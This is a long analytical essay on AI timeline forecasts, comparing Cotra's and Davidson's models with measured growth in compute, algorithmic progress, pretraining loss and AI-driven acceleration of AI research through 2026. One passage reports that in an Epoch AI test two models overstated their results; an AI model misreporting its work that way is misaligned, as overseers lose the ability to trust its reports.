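| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 companies would be able to afford almost any training run one could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100, they would be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history had performed.

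That last comparison may not be a true upper limit. Sempere (2022) pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the comparison counts the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in, which could take many orders of magnitude more computing to simulate. Cotra expected an environment to need much less computing than the AI inside it. That is reasonable for a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, but much less convincing for a worm at 10^4, since even a crude simulation of the soil around it would probably need more. Companies have avoided much of this computing by training models on text that people had already written.

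Karnofsky warned against very low probabilities, and giving transformative AI less than a 10% chance by 2036 is harder to defend now than it was in 2021. His upper limit of 50% now looks less sound, since many forecasters expect AGI by the early 2030s. The anchors were always better at limiting how late AI might arrive than how early, because an amount of computation that is enough for AI may be much more than it needs. To limit how early AI could arrive, Karnofsky had to rely on the possibility that long horizons would matter and on his own judgement that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data.

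## How fast computation and algorithms improved

To turn a requirement such as 10^34 FLOP into a date, a forecaster must also estimate how fast effective compute will grow. Cotra based her estimate on company spending, the price of computing and the pace of algorithmic progress. We can now check all three, and her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she had studied least.

### The inputs one by one

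The table gives yearly growth factors, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra's total is the one in Astral Codex Ten. Dividing it by her rate for algorithms gives 2.8 for training compute, and dividing that by her rate for prices gives 2.1 for early spending. Davidson's figures are the default settings in the interactive version of his model.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Epoch AI |
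|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | About 2.1, then 1.4 from 2025 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | Just above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | 1.2 |
| Training compute | 2.8 | About 2 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 to about 12 |

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and spending to double every two years after that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Her figure was high, but not by much for a five-year forecast in such a fast-growing field. Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including experiments, smaller models and serving customers.

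She also expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, so that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much each year. Epoch AI's estimates of this yearly increase range from 1.35 to 1.6 times, depending on the years compared.

Neither model included the length of training runs, which cannot keep growing for long anyway. Suppose a company's chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, and the company has to settle on them the day a run starts. If the run must end by a given date, a run of L years achieves effective compute in proportion to

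L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run, in years, is 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. This is about nine months at 3.6-fold annual growth and five months at 10.7-fold growth. Faster growth favors shorter runs because a company that waits can start with much better equipment and methods. The largest runs usually take three to four months by outside estimates, according to LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, so there may be little to gain from lengthening them.

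The forecasts failed on algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a fixed result would halve every two to three years, or roughly 1.3-fold progress a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Alexander sets a forecast of 3.6-fold growth against a measured 10.7. John Crox, whose 2025 report card on Davidson's model was Alexander's source for much of this, has about 2.5 against about 12. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the measured growth of training compute alone.)

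Both writers use threefold algorithmic progress, so their measured totals differ only because of their figures for training compute. Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimates of the FLOP in large training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. Alexander's figure of 3.6 is close to the product of Epoch AI's figures for spending and prices, 2.6 × 1.35 = 3.5. Fuller use of each chip and cheaper low-precision arithmetic could explain why the direct estimates are higher.

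The forecasts probably differ because growth in these models slows over time. Spending in Cotra's forecast had to rise steeply to reach $1 billion by 2025, and a growth factor of 3.6 per year fits those early years. After 2025, her rates multiply to 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.4 per year, close to the 2.5 in Davidson's default settings. The forecast was too slow by a factor of three each year in Alexander's comparison and by a factor of nearly five in Crox's.

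### Forty-four times less compute

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target: for 79.1% of the test images, the right label had to be among the network's five best guesses. They then trained newer networks until each one reached the target, and counted the operations:

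training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less training compute to reach the same accuracy as AlexNet had in 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training data and used half as much compute in each. The compute required halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year.

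Small choices had a large effect on the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Cotra lowered the rate of algorithmic improvement from 1.7 times a year to about 1.3. She thought the higher rate, measured on image recognition, would overstate progress towards transformative AI, because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on a transformative model, which might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control. She also considered a summary of Katja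 Grace's 2013 review of six older fields, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from that adjustment, and the rest came from the difference between AlexNet's task and the frontier.

The same paper contained signs of this. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in Go, the video game Dota 2 and machine translation. In translation, matching a 2014 system took 61 times less compute after three years, or 3.9-fold progress a year. They also estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about 14-fold a year. That exceeds the 10.7-fold a year that now looks so fast, although most of the growth came from bigger training runs.

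### Why an old task is a poor guide

Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, while many remained for frontier AI. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out new capabilities, such as tasks that a new method makes possible but that AlexNet could not have done with any practical amount of computation. Hernandez and Brown thought such capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the reductions in computation they had measured.

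The third reason is scale. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, some 600,000 times less than GPT-3, and some methods save a larger fraction of the compute in larger runs. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The factor that the new method saves is then proportional to

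C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.8, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^18 FLOP cuts it by a factor of 20 at 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who measured the method only on the small run would underestimate that factor tenfold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before it, grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a poor level of performance, 29 times less to reach a better one, and about 77 times less at the scale of 2017's models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress over a decade could come to only a factor of 20, or 1.35-fold a year. Cotra's forecast of 1.3-fold a year would have been a good one for models this small.

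### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. That would end at 3 × 10^35 FLOP, ten times the median of the medium-horizon anchor. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Years | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
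| Cotra's rates | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Her training compute, AlexNet's 1.7 for algorithms | 4.8 | 17.6 | 2037 |
| Her training compute, Epoch AI's 3 for algorithms | 8.4 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's figures for both | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2031 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten years. This supports Alexander's view that Cotra would have come very close if she had got that number right.

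Constant growth is a simplification. In the original model, spending stops outpacing the economy once a training run costs 1% of US GDP, and progress in chips and algorithms also levels off. This is why Cotra's median was about 2050, not 2041. Slow early growth also delays the date more in such a model than it would under constant growth, because it leaves more of the required growth for the later, slower years. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with faster inputs also gives a date near 2030.

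The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the result of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added in passing that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and he complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". He was wrong about which parameter would matter most, but right that the answer could depend on one or two rough guesses.

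Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. He also objected that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used fixed values for the halving times of prices and compute requirements. Based on the table above, a forecaster in 2020 who thought 1.3, 1.7 and 3 equally likely for algorithms would have had dates eight years apart, even with no doubt about the anchors. Cotra let readers change the settings, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

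### The trend that was too fast to last

Cotra was right to forecast spending and prices separately, as an earlier extrapolation shows. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year.

The largest training runs fell below the trend almost immediately after its last data point, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. Had the trend continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3, released that month, used only about twice as much. By July 2025, the trend line was more than 50,000 times higher than the estimated compute for Grok 4.

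In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated that if training compute kept growing at the same rate, a single training run would cost as much as US annual GDP by around 2026. They concluded that growth in compute would soon have to slow, and that progress would depend more on better algorithms.

The cost argument was correct about 11.5-fold annual growth, which no company could pay for and which had already ended. But companies could afford growth of around fourfold a year, and with algorithmic progress included, effective compute grew about as fast as raw compute had in the 2018 trend. Readers who expected AI to stall because of the cost argument were therefore badly misled. Cotra's model contained the same constraint, but she set the limit at 1% of GDP, which left room for decades of growth.

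### What the threefold figure measures

Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fits a formula to the performance, date and scale of 231 models. It implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year and a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Later models were usually also larger, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in performance came from better algorithms and how much from size.

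Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that factor of 22,000 from the gains of individual improvements. They trained small transformers, swapped out one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

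So the team extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, which is where the trend for notable models in general, not just the largest, stood in 2023. They got a total of 3,360. A factor of 352 came from the switch to the transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, and 2.6 from everything else. That is 2.1-fold progress a year. (Spread over the same 11 years, 22,000 is about 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than they look.)

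The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose transformers had at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with scale would therefore change it a lot. The experiments also left out many techniques used in recent open models, such as DeepSeek's method for compressing a model's working memory.

The paper's more important point is that the measured rate depends on the starting point. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with a technique that always halves the compute they need. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on Epoch AI's estimate, has since accepted the paper's main point about how his method treats gains that depend on scale, though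 he has smaller objections.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small in practice. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods rather than those of 2012, and compute grows only a few-fold in a year. In his made-up example, a company triples its compute and finds that its new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. At the old scale, it would have measured a factor of 2.5. Companies have not published the data that would settle this.

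Other measurements come out lower than Epoch AI's, partly because the researchers could afford only small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, so it may explain some of what they could not account for. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

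| Estimate | What it measures | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | Language models of all sizes, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Data and models together at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models with fixed data and size | 1.6 |

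The dispute has only a modest effect on Cotra's forecast if training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. Lowering the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 2.1-fold extends the time needed to gain twelve orders of magnitude from 11.7 years to 13.7. The dispute matters far more if compute stops growing, because much of the algorithmic progress would then stop too. A model that multiplies two independent growth rates would not account for this.

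### The break in 2026

None of these estimates covers the past year. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The measure is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. In terms of p, that is a rise from a typical 37% to 40% and then 47%.

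Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, the decline should slow if effective compute grows steadily, because each further reduction takes more effective compute.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how fast effective compute is now growing, so it is unclear whether the rate is much higher than 10.7-fold a year. No model can predict text perfectly, so some of the loss is unavoidable, and the estimate depends on how much. If the avoidable part falls as C^(−0.1), where C is effective compute and the exponent is a typical one, cutting the total loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 17 times as much effective compute when the unavoidable part is 0.3 and about 750 times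 as much when it is 0.6.

The post by gw instead attributes the steep line to OpenAI catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in March 2026 it released the results of two years of research all at once. On this view, the line's slope is little guide to the future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds little change in the scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and it changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4.

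The catching-up explanation fits the flat years before 2026 well. Comparable data from other companies would make it easier to test, and Kaplan (2026) has now published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies' curves are hard to compare point by point because they are based on different text and tokens, but if both broke at the same time, it would be hard to attribute the break to OpenAI's lost years.

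Pretraining loss also does not reflect anything companies do to a model afterwards, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost much more to run.

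The reverse has happened in 2026, with loss breaking its trend while two indices of capability have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

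Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress the loss figures don't measure. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a forecast based only on pretraining efficiency would leave out about half of the improvement.

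## AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts that multiply growth in computing by improvement in algorithms assume that people do the research. In takeoff models, AI does some of it, so each improvement can bring the next one sooner and growth rates can rise.

Robin Hanson, who had questioned Moravec's reliance on cheap computers, looked for such changes in the whole economy. In 2000 he fitted exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it. If the pattern continued, a fourth mode might begin within a century, and the economy would then double in days. There is no sign of a new mode so far. At 3% growth a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double. Hanson's data include only two transitions between modes, which is very little evidence for predicting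 a third.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve its own design and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many teams to advance together, because they would copy and buy each other's improvements. They argued mostly from analogies, such as the evolution of the human brain, and offered few numbers that anyone could check later.

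We can measure how far ahead the leader is. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, though they thought the true gap might be larger. A close race fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI that can redesign itself, so he could still be right about what happens once such an AI exists.

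### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2023), like Cotra, assumed that enough effective compute will produce AI that can do everything, and put the requirement at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's model also covers the earlier stages, when AI can do only some tasks. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably use it for that task after at most a year of adapting their work. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020.

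| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed to train it |
|---|---|
| First tasks | 10^30 FLOP |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

The gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, here four orders of magnitude, largely determines how long takeoff lasts. Davidson's estimates of this gap ranged from one to nine orders of magnitude. The difference in brain size between more and less capable people suggests a small gap. The difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggests a larger one, because it was about two orders of magnitude and going from 20% of tasks to all of them seems a bigger step.

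AI shortens the journey in two ways. Once it can do 6% of tasks, investors in the model "wake up" and spend much more. AI also does research, which improves software according to

software efficiency ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

Davidson set r at 1.25, so doubling the total effort makes software about 2.4 times as efficient. Research effort depends on how much work gets done on each task:

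research effort = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work on a task, and ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If ρ is 1, the extra work makes up for the shortage completely, while if ρ is very negative, the slowest task limits overall progress. Davidson set ρ to −0.5.

If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of the tasks and all the researchers move to the remaining ones, research effort rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^3 when ρ is −0.5. The factor is about 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 8 at 50% and 1,000 at 90%. These are upper limits, because AI labour is never unlimited and researchers also need computing power for experiments. But the steep rise at high f explains why most of the acceleration in the model comes near the end.

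Davidson's central dates were about 2036 for 20% of tasks and 2040 for all of them. He expected superintelligence one to twelve months later. In one of his rough calculations, doubling the efficiency of AI software currently takes 20,000 researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the next doubling might be a hundred times harder and take four million researcher-years. But a company that had just trained AGI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the chips used for training, and Davidson estimated that the copies would complete the doubling in about a month.

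One critic read the model's code and found that raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks a thousandfold, while leaving the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged, makes the investors' wake-up come about two and a half years earlier. This is because the code spaces all the thresholds using the same gap, so widening it above 20% also widens it below, and the requirement for 5% of tasks falls about twelvefold. The date for full automation may still hold, but the model is a poor guide to the early stages, which are the ones we can check first.

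### Crox's rerun

Crox updated the model in early 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates and a new estimate of how much AI could already do.

| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute only | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change was larger but less certain. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. An estimate of 2.5% implied that the original thresholds were much too high. Crox kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, but lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

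The feedback loop also matters less when inputs grow faster. At the twelvefold annual growth Crox used, effective compute rises 10,000-fold in 3.7 years even if AI does no research. That is about as long as Davidson's whole takeoff with the feedback loop included.

Crox then described three scenarios. In the aggressive one, AI would beat human researchers on nearly every older benchmark by the end of 2025, including the easier levels of FrontierMath, and would do all tasks by the end of 2026. The best scores on those FrontierMath levels were only around 40% at the end of 2025. Full automation came in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario and around 2035 in the conservative one.

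Several of his central expectations for 2025 came true. Anthropic introduced its third level of safety protections in May, and its annualised revenue grew about tenfold, at the top of his forecast range of three to ten times. He expected OpenAI to release its o4 model, but only a smaller version, o4-mini, appeared under that name. Nobody has a good way to check whether AI could do 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025 or 20% by now.

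For 2026, Crox expected AI to write strong first drafts of important work for people to refine, which is close to how many people use it. He also expected most of society to wake up to AGI. Whether that has happened is less clear, since the survey that Lifland and colleagues use to track public attention had shown no increase by August. He predicted mass layoffs "in certain industries" but gave no number, so that forecast is hard to grade.

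His most important prediction about takeoff was that AI would barely speed up overall progress in 2026 and 2027, and that the acceleration would start in 2028. If the evaluators who have looked inside Anthropic are right, it started earlier than he predicted.

### From coding to research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a more detailed model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding at a leading company and becomes an Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and human researchers are no longer needed. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of ways to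 improve.

The forecasters estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the length they thought it would need. They then adjusted the date for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's help with the research. They used a Monte Carlo model, with only some inputs based on data and the rest guessed.

The model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, mostly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, and Lifland had early 2032. By April they had changed these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time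 horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Changing the requirement in response to new evidence makes the method harder to test.

GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI, is closer to Davidson's. It derives the compute requirement in a similar way and also lets AI automate research in stages, but it embeds this in a model of the economy that calculates how much people ought to invest if they understood the returns. Actual spending is therefore only a partial test of the model. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

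### Three ways to reach one date

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of dating the Automated Coder. They no longer wanted to depend entirely on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. The new method they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

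time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift would reach 20 in 21 months, or about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the August uplift. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower limit, the date becomes spring 2030.

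The other new method fits a curve to the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this trend to the revenue they expected a company to have when it first built an Automated Coder.

The three methods are less independent than Kokotajlo suggested. He was struck that they gave him almost the same answer "independently", and became somewhat more confident. But all three run through the same model, with the same assumptions about future chips and staff. Programmers are also among the biggest customers for AI, so a better coding model raises revenue, uplift and the time horizon together. The same people guessed all three finishing lines. They tried not to look at the results when choosing values, but admitted that they might have been subconsciously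 biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, in November, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This was a large surprise to the forecasters, even though their three methods had agreed in August. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' versions, the probability of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

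### How much faster researchers work

The 1.7 figure is an inference from one investigation, and earlier estimates of uplift vary enormously.

| Date | People | Kind of estimate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | Randomised trial by METR | 0.84 |
| 2026 follow-up | Open-source developers | METR trial with selection problems | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| About September 2025 | Anthropic staff | Survey about coding | 1.25 |
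| April 2026 | Anthropic staff | Survey about coding | 4 |
| August 2026 | AI researchers in general | Private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 1.7 |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informal reports about all their work | 12 |

In METR's first trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The follow-up found a small benefit, but METR thinks this is an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part.

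This is good evidence against taking the staff surveys at face value. Lifland and colleagues reply that people may overestimate uplift, but that the growth in their answers is still informative unless the bias is growing too. That is true only for some kinds of bias. The developers in the first trial thought their uplift was 1.25 when it was actually 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in both surveys, their true uplift would have risen from 0.84 to about 2.7. Uplift minus 1 would then have been negative at the start, so it would have no doubling time to extrapolate.

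METR has since tried to measure acceleration at a whole company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times.

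Overall AI progress depends only partly on research, so doubling its pace implies that AI is speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement scales with the square root of researchers' work, so that work must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Because the easiest improvements go first, a company also needs ever more effort to keep up the new pace, which raises the estimate to about ten.

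Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12. The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on giving researchers' work and experiments equal weight. For methods to improve three times as fast, the required speed-up before the last step would be about 5 if researchers' work had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 if it had a weight of 0.3.

METR's result also has a wide margin of error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If 1.4 is right and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,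 so outsiders cannot check why METR attributed so much of the acceleration to AI.

Epoch AI's test in October is a reason for caution. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match one human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

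These results can both be true, because a model that cannot come up with good research ideas can still save its users a great deal of time by writing code and running experiments. Coding uplift would then be high and research taste poor, so the first stage of the AI Futures Model would be well advanced and the second would not. On this reading, Epoch AI's test is better evidence about when AI research will no longer require people, and METR's is better evidence about how fast a company moves while people are still involved.

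Companies now have rules that depend on this acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

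### The parts nobody has tested

We can now check forecasts of compute growth, and we have rough estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research so far. But the length of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much researchers have to wait for experiments.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let research effort grow as the number of researchers to the power λ. If experiments never hold anyone up, λ is 1, and otherwise it is lower. With r from Davidson's equation, each doubling of software efficiency takes

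b = 2^(1/r − λ)

times as long as the previous one. With r at 1.25 and λ at 1, b is 0.87, so progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit that the formula leaves out. With λ at 0.5, the weight Cotra gave to researchers' work, b is 1.23 and progress slows down unless the company gets more chips. Both values of λ are defensible, and they give opposite answers about whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion.

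The formula includes only the number of AI researchers. If those researchers also get better at choosing experiments, b falls. The AI Futures Model therefore uses its own version of b, based on research taste. In December 2025, the median b was about 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. The older model behind *AI 2027* used 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when b is 0.7 and 45 months when it is 1.2.

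Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for strong bottlenecks in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They note that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, better algorithms come from investment in compute, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Growth in time horizons must then be proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too. Their experimental evidence is limited, and the steady trends alone cannot prove that compute is the bottleneck, because researchers, spending and compute all grew together in those years.

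METR's findings count against strict proportionality, since Anthropic's pace of progress seems to have doubled without compute growing correspondingly faster. METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration in the next year. These findings give some support to the faster takeoff models, but a year is a short time to notice that ideas are getting harder to find, and AI had not yet replaced the people who choose the experiments.

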